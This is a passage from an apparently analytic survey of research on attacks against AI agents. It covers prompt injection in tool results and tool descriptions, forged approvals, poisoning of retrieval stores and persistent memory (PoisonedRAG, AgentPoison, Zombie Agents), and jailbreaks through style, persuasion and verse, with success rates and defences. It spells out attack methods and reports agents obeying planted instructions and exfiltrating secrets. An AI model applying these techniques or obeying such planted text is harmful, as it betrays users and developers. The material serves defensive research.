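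GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as required steps in the user's task and carried them out. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who looked only at the finished work would rarely have noticed anything wrong.

INFUSE gives mixed evidence on whether more capable models obey planted text more often. GPT-5 obeyed it about three times as often as GPT-5-Nano, and Qwen2.5-32B obeyed it more often than the 14-billion-parameter version. In the Llama and Gemma families, however, the larger model obeyed it less often. Across models, attack success had only a weak negative correlation (−0.28) with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

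The software logged the surface through which each payload arrived, but the paper reports success rates by task, not by surface. They range from 52% for a technical writing task and 50% for organising files to less than 5% for image processing. Nguyen and colleagues looked more closely at five tasks with high rates, and in all five the user's instructions required the agent to read certain material. They did not examine any low-rate tasks in the same way, so this only suggests a possible cause.

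### Refusals and chat-safety classifiers

In INFUSE, every model explicitly refused in at most 1.0% of runs. In most runs, the agent continued its task and the attack failed, but this doesn't show whether the model had rejected the payload or just never acted on it.

Agents rarely refused, and 98 of the 100 refusals in an earlier version of the dataset left the user's task undone. Some agents stopped because they believed a forged business rule that told them to, which is a success for an attacker who wants to obstruct the work. Nguyen and colleagues found 14 runs in which the agent explicitly recognised an injection, 13 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and one from Claude Haiku 4.5.

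Refusal training may offer little protection here, because many INFUSE payloads request ordinary administrative changes, such as lowering a version number or adding a debug setting.

The same problem could affect safety classifiers made for chat. Nguyen and colleagues tested two of these, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, by putting each between the environment and the agent. The classifier checked every result that might contain a payload for attempts to override instructions or inject malicious behaviour. If it flagged the text, the software replaced it with a placeholder. This position gave the classifiers a chance to catch the payload, unlike a filter that runs only on the user's message.

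For this test, the researchers chose tasks on which attacks often worked. The attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time with no defence, 44.0% with Llama Guard and 43.8% with Qwen3Guard, so each classifier stopped only about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Telling the agent to ignore instructions in files and terminal output, and repeating this after every result, cut the rate to 14.3%. For four of the five models, the comparison with this last defence covers only seven of the ten tasks, but the gap is too wide for the missing tasks to explain all of it.

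This is the most direct test so far of whether defences built for user input carry over to tool results, but Nguyen and colleagues did not also give the classifiers the same requests as user messages. It is therefore unclear whether the classifiers are worse at screening tool results or bad at recognising these particular requests anywhere. The second explanation is quite plausible. None of the 20 attacks in the test was a data theft. They included making a build script carry on after errors and silencing a scheduler's email notifications, neither of which looks much like the hate speech or weapons advice that chat classifiers usually screen for. Either way, a developer who simply moved one of these classifiers to the tool boundary would have stopped few of the attacks.

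A detector trained on injections did better in Lin and colleagues' experiments. On Qwen3-max, it cut the success rate of payloads in returned values from 75% to 8%, and that of the AgentDojo attacks from 39% to 8%. But it also cut the agent's completion rate on user tasks without an attack from 80% to 44%, presumably because it blocked harmless results as well. False rules in tool descriptions succeeded about 90% of the time with or without the detector.

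### Payloads disguised as part of a tool

Those false rules come from SIREN, a benchmark that Lin and colleagues built on AgentDojo. It has 959 cases and 496 tools, many of which do nearly the same thing. The tools also fail at random, so the agent faces genuine errors as well as forged ones. The attacker is a compromised tool provider, who has more control than someone who can only edit a web page. The table gives success rates without defences.

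| Attack | Cases | What the attacker writes | Qwen3-max | Gemini-2.5-pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit directive | 174 | A forged rule in a tool's description | 89% | 65% |
| Dependency trap | 184 | A false prerequisite in the description | 71% | 70% |
| Feature inducement | 179 | Attractive claims in the description | 65% | 54% |
| Runtime hijacking | 272 | A false next step in a returned value | 75% | 57% |
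| Error hijacking | 150 | A false recovery procedure in an error message | 67% | 49% |

Over half of the cases (537) use tool descriptions, which reach the model before any tool has run, so a filter that checks only tool results would miss these cases too.

Feature inducement is unusual because it needs no command. The description might present the attacker's tool as an improved file reader with automatic summaries, and the agent picks it. Choosing the tool with the better description is reasonable if the agent can't check the claim. The 65% and 54% therefore measure misplaced trust in a description more than obedience to an injected instruction. Error hijacking also relies on reasonable behaviour, since trying a backup tool after a failure is often the right thing to do.

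### Fake approvals in network operations

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of test to agents that run computer networks. The agent reads tickets, logs and chat messages, and can apply configuration changes. Forty of the 130 scenarios contain weak attacks, which bluntly tell the agent to ignore policy or skip approval. Another 40 contain strong attacks, which might claim that a manager has already approved a change or that a vendor urgently requires it.

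Across three small open models, the agent chose an unsafe tool in 67.5% of the weak cases and 97.5% of the strong ones. Some of this difference may come from the scenarios rather than the register, because Shayoni and colleagues don't present the weak and strong cases as the same requests in two forms. The rate over both kinds of attack also differed widely between models, at 96% for Qwen2.5-7B and 59% for Llama3.1-8B. All three models have only seven or eight billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence of how larger models would behave.

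The benchmark also has 40 harmless scenarios and ten in which a configuration change is legitimate. The last ten expose defences that work by blocking everything. A ban on the configuration tool reduced unsafe actions to 5% of attack cases, but it also stopped every approved change. In those 5% of cases, the agent disclosed the network's layout through a tool that the ban didn't cover.

A rule checked a separate approval record before any high-impact change and restricted access to the network's layout. It stopped all 240 attacks and let the approved changes through. Shayoni and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on the attacker being unable to alter the record. None of the attacks came with a valid approval, so the result shows little more than that the rule works as designed.

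Each test ends when the agent first chooses a tool, so the benchmark doesn't cover attacks in which an agent makes a harmless call, reads a payload in the result and then does something harmful.

### Stealing a secret through web search

In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) compared many models on the same task. Their agent could fetch web pages and search a company's knowledge base, which contained a secret code. The user asked for a summary of a blog post. The post contained instructions, written in white on a white background, for the agent to look up the code, insert it into a web address on the attacker's server, and request that address. The request itself delivered the code, so the agent needed no tool for sending data.

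The researchers put this instruction into 89 attack templates and made 12 versions of each, including an unmodified one. They tried each version once on each model, which made 1,068 attempts per model. Grok 4 gave away the code in 72.4% of attempts, Qwen3-235B in 28.3% and Llama 4 Scout in 14.8%. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5-Nano and gpt-oss-120b never did. The attacks' success rate had no clear relation to model size, but it tended to be similar for models from the same company. Rall and colleagues attribute the low rates for OpenAI's models to training in whose instructions take priority, which is plausible, though their experiment didn't test it.

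Disguising the payload usually made it less effective. The unmodified templates succeeded a little over 12% of the time on average, and encodings such as Base64 and binary succeeded less often. An encoded payload may get past a filter, but the model still has to decode it and follow the instructions, and none of the models seemed able to do this with binary.

Some of the most effective templates were role-play and persona jailbreaks, and several had been public since 2023. The best worked on up to 30% of the models without modification. Persona text written for a chatbot can therefore be part of a successful attack planted in a web page. But the results don't separate the effect of the persona from that of the instruction it accompanied. This agent also routinely looks up information and requests web addresses, so it might not have refused the instruction even without the persona.

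### Why the rates differ and what the benchmarks leave out

Attacks on GPT-5-Nano had a success rate of zero in the web-search study and 8.4% in INFUSE. Ordinary injections against gpt-oss-20b succeeded in 26% of Ye and colleagues' attempts, but the same model leaked the secret code in only 1.0% of Rall and colleagues'. Such gaps are expected because the studies used different payloads and defined success differently. Rall and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the code reached the attacker's server. Shayoni and colleagues counted it if the agent chose an unsafe tool, and INFUSE's judge counts it if the agent has merely begun to comply.

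Whether an attack works also depends on the harness. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked in INFUSE's simple harness and replayed them, with the same models and tasks, in two coding products, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Only 102 (22.4%) worked again. This doesn't measure how many attacks the products block, because the researchers replayed only attacks that had already succeeded once, and some of those would probably have failed on any second attempt. GPT-4o-mini also completed only 14% to 21% of the user's tasks in these products, which gave it fewer chances to do harm.

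Most of the payloads are also fixed. INFUSE tested every model on the same 56 handwritten attacks. A real attacker can change a payload that fails, as adaptive benchmarks such as AutoDojo and human red-teamers do, so the rates probably understate what a persistent attacker could achieve. But the test environments lack some protections that a company might have. For example, INFUSE counts an attempt to upload a private key as a successful attack, even though a company's network controls might have blocked the upload.

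Delayed attacks are missing as well. Chu reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions.

AgentDojo groups its cases by the attacker's goal, INFUSE by the type of harm and where the payload sits, SIREN by the part of the tool the attacker controls, and NetInjectBench by how convincing the attack is and whose authority it claims. None of these benchmarks classifies payloads by what they change. Nearly all the payloads are prompt injections, and many use an official register, as in INFUSE's forged audit notice, SIREN's system rules and NetInjectBench's fake approvals. Only the web-search study includes text about who the model is supposed to be.

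Self-effacement is hard to test with these designs. AgentDojo checks that a model will carry out an attacker's goal when the user requests it, but a test of self-effacement has to start from a request that the model refuses.

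## Experiments with poisoned retrieval stores and agent memory

In most benchmark tests, the payload sits in an email, web page or file that the agent has to open for its task. A retrieval store, by contrast, may hold millions of passages, and the model reads only a handful of them for any one question. The attacker therefore has to write text that the search software will select and that also changes what the model does. Agent memory works in a similar way, except that the agent writes the entries itself.

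### How a store selects the top k passages

The stores in these experiments search by meaning, not by keyword. A model called an encoder turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers, and gives similar lists to texts about similar things. When a question arrives, an encoder does the same to the question, and the software scores every passage:

$$S(Q,T_i)=\operatorname{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\,f_T(T_i)\big)$$

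Here $Q$ is the question, $T_i$ is a passage, and $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders for questions and passages, which may be the same model. $\operatorname{Sim}$ compares the two lists, usually by their dot product or the cosine of the angle between them. Only the $k$ passages with the highest scores go into the prompt. The part of the system that does this is called the retriever.

Suppose a library's assistant answers from a small store with $k = 5$, and a user asks when the library closes on Saturdays. The right answer is 5 pm, and an attacker wants the assistant to say 8 pm. The scores in the table are invented.

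| Passage in the store | Score |
|---|---|
| Opening hours, with 5 pm for Saturdays | 0.82 |
| Staffing notice that also gives 5 pm | 0.78 |
| Weekend events for children | 0.71 |
| Contact details | 0.66 |
| How to renew a book | 0.61 |
| History of the building | 0.52 |

An attacker's passage that only repeats the user's question might score 0.97 and rank first, pushing out the page on renewals. It contains no closing time, though, so the assistant would still answer 5 pm. A fake news item about evening opening until 8 pm could change the answer, but with a score of 0.58 it would rank sixth and the model would never read it.

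The attacker can also join the two, putting the question before the news item. This passage contains the false time and ranks first, with a score of 0.91. The model now reads one false passage and two correct ones, and could give either answer. Five reworded versions with scores from 0.85 to 0.91 would take all five places and leave the true opening hours in sixth.

### The two conditions in PoisonedRAG

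In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) used this idea to build an attack. They call the two requirements the retrieval condition (the retriever must select the passage for the target question) and the generation condition (the passage must lead the model to the false answer). Each planted passage is $P = S \oplus I$, where $S$ meets the retrieval condition, $I$ meets the generation condition, and $\oplus$ joins the two texts.

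1. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, and has a language model write $I$, a passage of about 30 words that supports the false answer.
2. The attacker gives $I$ to a model as its only context and asks the question. If the model doesn't give the false answer, the attacker generates another passage. This took between one and three tries on average.
3. The attacker puts $S$ in front. Without access to the retriever, $S$ is simply the question, since no text is more similar to a question than the question itself. An attacker who has the retriever's weights can start from the question and swap words to raise the score further:

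$$S=\arg\max_{S'}\operatorname{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\,f_T(S'\oplus I)\big)$$

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three standard datasets, whose stores held 2.7 million to 8.8 million passages. They used 100 questions for each dataset and planted five passages per question. When the attacker had no knowledge of the retriever and the system ran on Google's PaLM 2, the attack succeeded on 97% of questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. With seven other models, including GPT-4, the rates were between 88% and 98%. The paper's summary figure is 90%. A program counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply. When the researchers read the replies themselves, they found similar rates, though GPT-4's rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

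Knowing the retriever's weights made little difference, because the simple method already got nearly all the planted passages into the top five. The researchers also tried texts that satisfy only one of the conditions. These are the results on Natural Questions with PaLM 2:

| Planted text | Share of planted texts retrieved | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| An optimised string of characters meant to force the answer | 0% | 2% |
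| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question and the false passage | 96% | 97% |

The third row shows that a false passage alone may be similar enough to the question. On HotpotQA, it succeeded every time. Someone who writes a plausible false article on a subject may therefore meet both conditions without knowing anything about retrieval.

The number of planted passages in the top five mattered more. With one, the attack succeeded on 48% of the Natural Questions items. The rate rose to 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five.

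*AgentPoison* (2024) describes another early attack, aimed at agents that consult a memory or knowledge base. An optimisation algorithm searches for a trigger, a short piece of text that moves any query containing it into a small, distinct region of the embedding space. The retriever then finds the attacker's entries when a query contains the trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to guess a whole question. The attack requires no model training, and *AgentPoison* tests it on three agents. But the query has to contain the trigger. An attacker who can't type into the user's conversation must choose words that users write anyway or find another way to insert the trigger, and both restrict the attack.

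### Thirteen attacks on one system

These early attacks used different models, questions and stores. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran thirteen attacks on the same setup, with GPT-4o-mini as the model and five retrieved passages. Some of the attacks try to make the system give a false answer, and others try to make it refuse to answer, either for a chosen question or whenever a trigger appears.

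The researchers used five standard question sets and made two larger versions of each by adding passages that contain the correct answers. The table shows how the added passages affected six of the attacks on Natural Questions.

| Attack | Aim | Original store | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, retriever unknown | False answer | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Planted instruction, retriever known | False answer | 97% | 14% | 10% |
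| CorruptRAG-AS | False answer | 89% | 14% | 0% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | False answer | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| JamInject | Refusal | 85% | 3% | 2% |
| AgentPoison | Refusal on a trigger | 99% | 5% | 3% |

PoisonedRAG did much worse here than in its own paper, even on the original store. Zhang and colleagues think the different language model is the likely reason. Two trigger-based attacks also fell short of their published results, and one, Phantom, never succeeded on Natural Questions.

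The drop in the larger stores helps explain a disagreement about PoisonedRAG. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which introduced CorruptRAG, claims that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted passages outnumber those with the correct answer in the top results. Yet one planted passage among five succeeded 48% of the time. The other four were clean, but they didn't necessarily contain the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that most Natural Questions items bring up just one passage with the correct answer. The planted and correct passages are then equal in number, so one would expect a success rate of roughly half. The claim is therefore too strong as a rule, though the balance between false and correct passages clearly matters.

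A store with many passages on the same fact is therefore harder to poison. The protection is weaker for obscure facts, which may appear in only one document. Even in the largest store, the stronger CorruptRAG attack succeeded on 44% of the MS-MARCO questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a design that maximises the effect of each planted passage. Retrieving more passages doesn't help by itself, because in the original Natural Questions store the additional ones were mostly irrelevant.

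All ten language models in a further comparison were vulnerable, but Claude resisted much better than the others, especially when the attacker wanted a false answer. This comparison dates from early 2025, so it can't be used to rank current models.

The seven defences varied widely in effectiveness on Natural Questions. A filter for oddly worded passages had almost no effect, presumably because a language model had written many of the planted passages in fluent prose. TrustRAG, which combines filtering with other changes to the system, held every attack's success rate to 6% or less, and the system answered 67% to 82% of the questions correctly while under attack. The benchmark uses existing attacks, so an attacker who knew about TrustRAG might do better.

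### Planted falsehoods and planted instructions

PoisonedRAG plants false information in the retrieval store, so the assistant still does what the user asked but gives a wrong answer, such as the wrong closing time for a shop. A planted instruction is meant to make the assistant do something the user didn't ask for, such as sending the conversation to a web address.

A planted falsehood doesn't really fit any of the three kinds of attack defined at the start, because it adds no task, leaves the model's identity alone and doesn't need a particular register. A model that repeats the falsehood isn't quite disobeying its developer either, since the system prompt in Zou and colleagues' experiments instructs it to answer from the retrieved passages.

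False passages and planted instructions can also pursue the same goal, since an instruction can tell the model which answer to give. Neither method seems to be better in general. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, instructions succeeded 62%, 93% and 71% of the time on the three datasets, less often than false passages, partly because the retriever selected fewer of them on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, instructions planted without knowledge of the retriever succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 62% for PoisonedRAG's false passages.

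Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, trained a small detector that caught 99.4% of the malicious passages in its own test set, most of which contained instructions. It caught only 0.7% of 300 false passages from PoisonedRAG. A false passage contains no command for such a detector to find, so someone would have to check whether its claim is true.

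A falsehood can still cause a harmful action if the agent acts on it. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier, and the agent looks up the supplier's account number in a store where an attacker has planted their own. The agent makes the requested payment with the expected tool, but the money goes to the attacker. A check that compares the agent's actions with the user's request might find nothing wrong unless it also has a reliable source for the account number.

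### Agents that search more than once

In a simple RAG system, the software searches once, with the user's question. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of "agentic RAG", describe systems in which the model decides when to search and writes each query in light of what it has read so far. In their notation, the agent chooses an action $a_t$ from its working memory $\mathcal{M}_t$, and whatever it finds, $o_t$, joins that memory:

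$$a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\mathcal{M}_t),\qquad \mathcal{M}_{t+1}=\mathcal{M}_t\cup\{o_t\}$$

Letting an agent run its own searches could help or hurt an attacker. More searches give a planted passage more chances to appear, and once the agent has read it, the passage can influence the next query. But the attacker wrote the passage to match the user's question and can't be sure what the agent will search for.

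The PoisonedRAG experiments suggest that the second effect is larger, at least for an attack designed for a single search. Zou and colleagues tested their poisoned passages on a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and searching. The attack succeeded on 72% of the Natural Questions items, 58% of HotpotQA and 52% of MS-MARCO, compared with 97%, 99% and 91% in the simple system.

Different wording explains only part of this. When the researchers had GPT-4 rephrase the questions before a single search, the attack's success rate fell by just 6 to 12 percentage points. The agent may also have split some questions into parts and found passages that the attacker hadn't tried to displace. This would fit the large drop on HotpotQA, whose questions require evidence from several documents, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

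Zhang and colleagues found that poisoned passages written for simple RAG still worked in many of the more elaborate designs. The passages were less effective in conversations where the software rewrites each query using the earlier dialogue. They also did poorly against FLARE, a design that skips the search when it seems unnecessary and so exposes the model to fewer passages.

Agents that retrieve examples of their own past work were highly vulnerable. These agents search a memory of earlier problems and solutions and use the matches to plan the next task. An attacker who adds a false example can influence which tool the agent calls, even if the example looks like a record of something that worked. Zhang and colleagues needed only small changes to adapt the older attacks because the search depends mainly on similarity to the user's query.

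### Payloads that persist in memory

The attacker may not need to reach such a memory directly, because the agent can save the payload there. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks of this kind, describes memory with two operations:

$$M_t=U(M_{t-1},\tau_t),\qquad c_t=\rho(M_{t-1},x_t)$$

Before session $t$ begins, $\rho$ retrieves the memory entries $c_t$ that seem relevant to the user's request $x_t$. After the session, the operation $U$ updates the old memory $M_{t-1}$ using $\tau_t$, the record of the session. The attacker alters a tool result in one session, and the altered result becomes part of $\tau_t$. If $U$ saves it, $\rho$ can retrieve it in a later session, even though the attacker changes no later tool results and never touches the memory system. MemoryDojo begins to fill the gap in benchmarks that Chu pointed out.

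*Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-phase attack. In the infection phase, the agent reads the attacker's web page during an ordinary task and saves the payload through its normal memory update. In the trigger phase, the payload returns during an unrelated task and instructs the agent to send the conversation to the attacker's server or run a command. The payload describes these actions as safety measures, so the attack combines prompt injection with an official register.

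How the payload survives depends on the type of memory. One type is a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent text up to a length $L$:

$$M_{j+1}=\operatorname{Truncate}(M_j\oplus C_j,\,L)$$

Here $C_j$ is the text of session $j$. An ordinary payload drops out of the window once enough new text arrives. The payload in this attack therefore contains an instruction to reopen the attacker's page before each action, and each visit puts a fresh copy into the window.

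The other type is a searchable store, which keeps old entries but may never retrieve them. A payload saved during a shopping task is unlikely to match a later request about flights. Yang and colleagues dealt with this by surrounding copies of the instruction with sentences on many common topics, so that almost any request would resemble at least one copy.

The attacked agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. The sliding-window agents first did three rounds of tasks designed to lead them to the malicious page, then 20 rounds of unrelated tasks. The payload stayed in the window for the entire test, while ordinary injections eventually disappeared.

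For the searchable store, the researchers used a database of 3,000 entries and ran 300 rounds of baited tasks before the 20 unrelated ones. The agent saved about 240 copies of the payload, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. When the agent retrieved 50 entries for an unrelated task, about 23 were malicious. A random selection would have included about four, so the added sentences seem to have made the payload much easier to retrieve.

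These conditions favour the attacker far more than those in PoisonedRAG, where the attacker planted five passages among millions. The experiment used 300 baited tasks, although Yang and colleagues' summary describes turning a one-time injection into a lasting compromise. They also describe a medical agent and a shopping agent that each become infected after one visit to a malicious page, but they give no success rates for these cases, so it is unclear how often one visit is enough.

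How the agent wrote its memory made the largest difference. When it stored the raw history of each session, the attack succeeded in about 77% of later rounds. This fell to about 12% when it stored reflections on the session, and to between 3% and 15% when it stored refined lessons from experience. Yang and colleagues reject storing reflections or lessons as a defence because some payloads still became lasting rules. If rounds were independent, a 12% chance in each would give a 92% chance of at least one success in 20 rounds. The true chance could be much lower because the rounds are probably not independent. If the agent leaves the payload out of its notes at the start, all the later rounds are safe.

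A summary stored in memory can contain instructions as well as facts, even without an attacker. OpenAI has reported that models sometimes write instructions to themselves in the summaries that carry a long task forward.

Three prompt-based defences reduced the attack's success rate by only 10 to 15 percentage points, leaving it above 60%. However, two of them did not cover the memory. One put markers around the current web page and told the model never to obey instructions between them, but the retrieved memory came after the closing marker. Another warned that someone might try to change the user's task, without mentioning memory. The results show that protecting only the web page is not enough, but it remains unclear how well the same markers would work if they were also put around the memory.

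### What the attacker has to know and control

The experiments make different assumptions about the attacker's access. None of the attacks in the table requires the language model's weights.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | How the text gets in |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, simple version | The target question | Through a source that feeds the store |
| PoisonedRAG, optimised version | The target question and the retriever's weights | Through a source that feeds the store |
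| CorruptRAG | The target question | Through a source that feeds the store |
| AgentPoison | The retriever's weights and the store's contents, but not the user's questions | Through new entries in the store or memory |
| Zombie Agents | Nothing about the model's weights, the memory's contents or the user's history | Through a web page that the agent reads and saves |

It is realistic to assume that an attacker knows the retriever when a developer uses a public one. Zou and colleagues cite ChatRTX, an Nvidia application whose default retriever anyone can download. This knowledge is most useful when the software compares embeddings by dot product. Zhang and colleagues found dot product easier to attack than cosine similarity, probably because the attacker can also raise the score by making the numbers in the embedding larger.

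Write access is harder to judge. The attackers in the first three rows don't need an account on the database, because they can edit a Wikipedia article or publish a page that the developer later collects. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. They also attacked a chatbot they had built on 21 million passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and succeeded on at least 94% of the questions without knowing which retriever it used. But they added the planted passages to the database themselves. A real attacker's edit would have to stay on the site until someone copied it, and the software might then split the text in the wrong place or combine it with other sentences. The high success rates therefore apply to passages already in the store.

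The attack in *Zombie Agents* does include this step, since the agent has to read the page and save the payload itself. The attacker still has to get the agent to visit the page, which the baited tasks ensured. In the sliding-window version, the page must also stay online, because the payload survives only while the agent keeps returning to the page.

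## Experiments on register

The benchmarks with official-sounding payloads don't show how much the register contributed, because the researchers didn't also plant the same requests in plain wording. Other researchers have tried to measure the effect of register separately, mostly with requests that the user types.

### Holding the request fixed

The basic method is to take a set of requests, rewrite each in another style without changing what it asks for, and compare how often the model complies. Suppose a library's assistant has instructions not to reveal which librarian works on Saturdays. An experimenter asks for the name in a plain sentence, then in a formal letter, then in a rhyming couplet. Let $y_i(s)$ be 1 if the model complies with request $i$ in style $s$, and 0 if it doesn't. Over $n$ requests, the effect of the style is

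$$\Delta(s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i(s)-y_i(\text{plain})\big]$$

If 10 of 100 requests succeed when written plainly and 25 succeed when written as letters, the effect is 15 percentage points. Each request is compared with itself, so it doesn't matter if some are easier than others.

Changing a request's register without changing its content is hard. A request rewritten as a couplet has to rhyme, so it uses different words and may be vaguer about what the writer wants. The model might comply only because the couplet lacks a word that usually triggers a refusal. The plain and restyled requests also need the same number of attempts, since a request tried in ten styles has ten chances to succeed.

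### How persuasion differs

Persuasion adds a reason or social pressure to the request. A letter that asks for the librarian's name in formal language changes only the register, but it becomes persuasion if it also mentions that the other librarians have already given their names.

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven principles of persuasion on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers asked each model for help making six regulated substances. Each persuasive prompt had a control of similar length, tone and context that left the principle out. The researchers ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in all. Compliance rose from 35.3% with the controls to 51.3% with persuasion.

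The largest rise, from 47% to 83%, came from commitment, in which the user first asks an easier related question and the model answers it. Praise and other forms of liking had a small effect (19% to 26%). Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles by these figures, because the effects depended heavily on how they wrote each prompt. They also chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so the average rise of 16 points may not apply to requests that models refuse almost every time.

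Two of the principles, authority and unity, come close to register manipulation, which includes changing who appears to be speaking. In the authority example, the user describes a scene in which either a stranger or Marie Curie asks the same question. In the unity example, the speaker is either a stranger or the listener's sister. Neither version gives a reason to comply, yet compliance rose from 25% to 35% for authority and from 23% to 45% for unity. The apparent speaker can therefore matter without any added argument. However, the speaker here is a character in the user's story, and the model has no reason to think that the message came from someone else.

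### Eleven styles

In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) rewrote harmful requests in eleven styles, including fearful, curious, compassionate, polite, flattering and threatening. They took 156 requests from MultiJail, 156 from JailbreakHub and 200 from HarmBench, three public collections for testing jailbreaks. They either inserted each request into a fixed template or had GPT-4.1 rewrite it freely. They then gave the rewritten requests to 16 models, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers.

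The free rewrites generally worked better than the templates. The largest rise in percentage points was for Llama 3.2 3B on HarmBench, from 7.0% to 64.5%. On the same collection, GPT-4o mini went from 9.0% to 28.0% and Grok 4 from 14.0% to 28.5%.

These rates seem to count a request as successful if any of the eleven styles worked. The table compares them with the rates for single styles. The first two columns of figures are averages of the paper's results for the 16 models.

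| Collection | Original wording | Free rewrites | Single styles, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 10% | 36% | 2% to 14% |
| MultiJail | 5% | 29% | 3% to 7% |
| JailbreakHub | 32% | 49% | 10% to 13% |

If the best single style succeeded 14% of the time on HarmBench, 36% can hardly be the rate for an average style. An attacker gains a lot by sending all eleven versions, but with only one attempt gains little and may do worse than with the original wording. Only the curious, fearful and compassionate styles beat the original on HarmBench, and every style did much worse than the original on JailbreakHub. The rewriting may have spoiled tricks already in the JailbreakHub prompts, or the paper may have calculated the single-style rates differently.

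If the rates are comparable, style mostly changes which requests succeed. Fearful versions succeeded on 13.2% of HarmBench requests, but 9.7 points of this came from requests that had failed in their original wording, so only 3.5% of requests succeeded in both wordings. Since the original wording succeeded about 10% of the time, about 7% of all requests must have succeeded in their original wording but failed in the fearful style.

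Panda and Rai then tested a defence in which GPT-4.1 rewrites the user's message in a neutral style before the target model receives it. This reduced the average success rate on HarmBench from 36% to 11%, about the same as for the original wording. The result supports their view that style caused the successes, but GPT-4.1 may also have made the requests themselves milder. They didn't test attackers who know about the rewriting. Because the defence rewrites only the user's message, it wouldn't affect text from a web page unless the developer also applied it to tool results.

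### Formal and colloquial Bengali

People change register in everyday writing too, not only in fearful or flattering requests that can sound contrived. Bengali has distinct formal and colloquial varieties, which *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026) uses to build a benchmark called BanglaSafe. Its 879 prompts cover 17 kinds of harm, such as fraud through mobile payment services common in Bangladesh, and fall into five conditions that vary the language, the register and the claimed authority. The researchers tested 18 models and collected 15,822 answers.

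The table separates at least partly harmful answers from strictly harmful ones. A partly harmful answer might name the tactics criminals use without giving full instructions.

| Condition | At least partly harmful | Strictly harmful |
|---|---|---|
| English, direct question | 50.4% | 18.7% |
| English, institutional researcher | 53.4% | 20.8% |
| Bengali, formal journalism | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Bengali, colloquial | 45.8% | 7.7% |
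| Bengali, institutional | 55.7% | 14.0% |

Requests written as formal journalism succeeded 17 percentage points more often than matched requests in colloquial Bengali. The gap in strictly harmful answers was only about six points, and English requests produced more of those answers than formal Bengali ones did. Formal journalism therefore led models to answer more often, but usually in less detail.

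The formal and colloquial prompts differ in more than register. The formal ones are written as newspaper reporting, while the colloquial ones are written as requests to a friend for help or descriptions of a personal emergency. One of the researchers inspected 200 harmful or partly harmful answers to the formal prompts and found that 97% were written as newspaper articles, with invented bylines and named experts. The models seem to have treated the prompt as a writing assignment. Formal language might have had a smaller effect without the newspaper framing.

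Claiming to represent an institution added only 2.9 points in English. Islam and colleagues also report a figure of 4.4 points for authority, but it compares institutional prompts in English with those in Bengali, so it measures the effect of language. In Bengali, institutional prompts succeeded less often than journalistic ones, so an official voice isn't always the most effective register.

The figures also depend on Claude Opus 4.7, which generated 570 of the prompts and judged all the answers. Bengali speakers reviewed the generated prompts. The model's agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial, and the two human annotators often disagreed over whether an answer was partly or strictly harmful. The main findings held with Gemini 3.1 Pro as a second judge.

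### Requests in verse

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested a more drastic change of style, poetry, in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. They first wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each describing a scene through metaphor and ending with an explicit instruction. Across 25 models, the poems succeeded 62% of the time, with rates ranging from 0% for GPT-5-Nano to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results include no rate for the same 20 requests in prose, so they don't show how much of the 62% is due to the verse.

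The larger experiment does make this comparison. The researchers took 1,200 harmful requests from a benchmark by MLCommons, an industry consortium, and had DeepSeek-R1 turn each into a poem. Success rose from 8.1% in prose to 43.1% in verse. These are the results for some of the models:

| Model | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat-v3.1 | 8.8% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.2% | 66.7% |
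| Kimi K2 | 6.8% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-max | 2.9% | 55.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.8% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3% | 0.6% |

The paper's abstract gives success rates "up to 18 times higher" in verse, but that figure seems to be for Qwen3-max, and the overall rise is about fivefold. "Universal" in the title is also too strong, since verse made Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly safer and had little effect on several other models.

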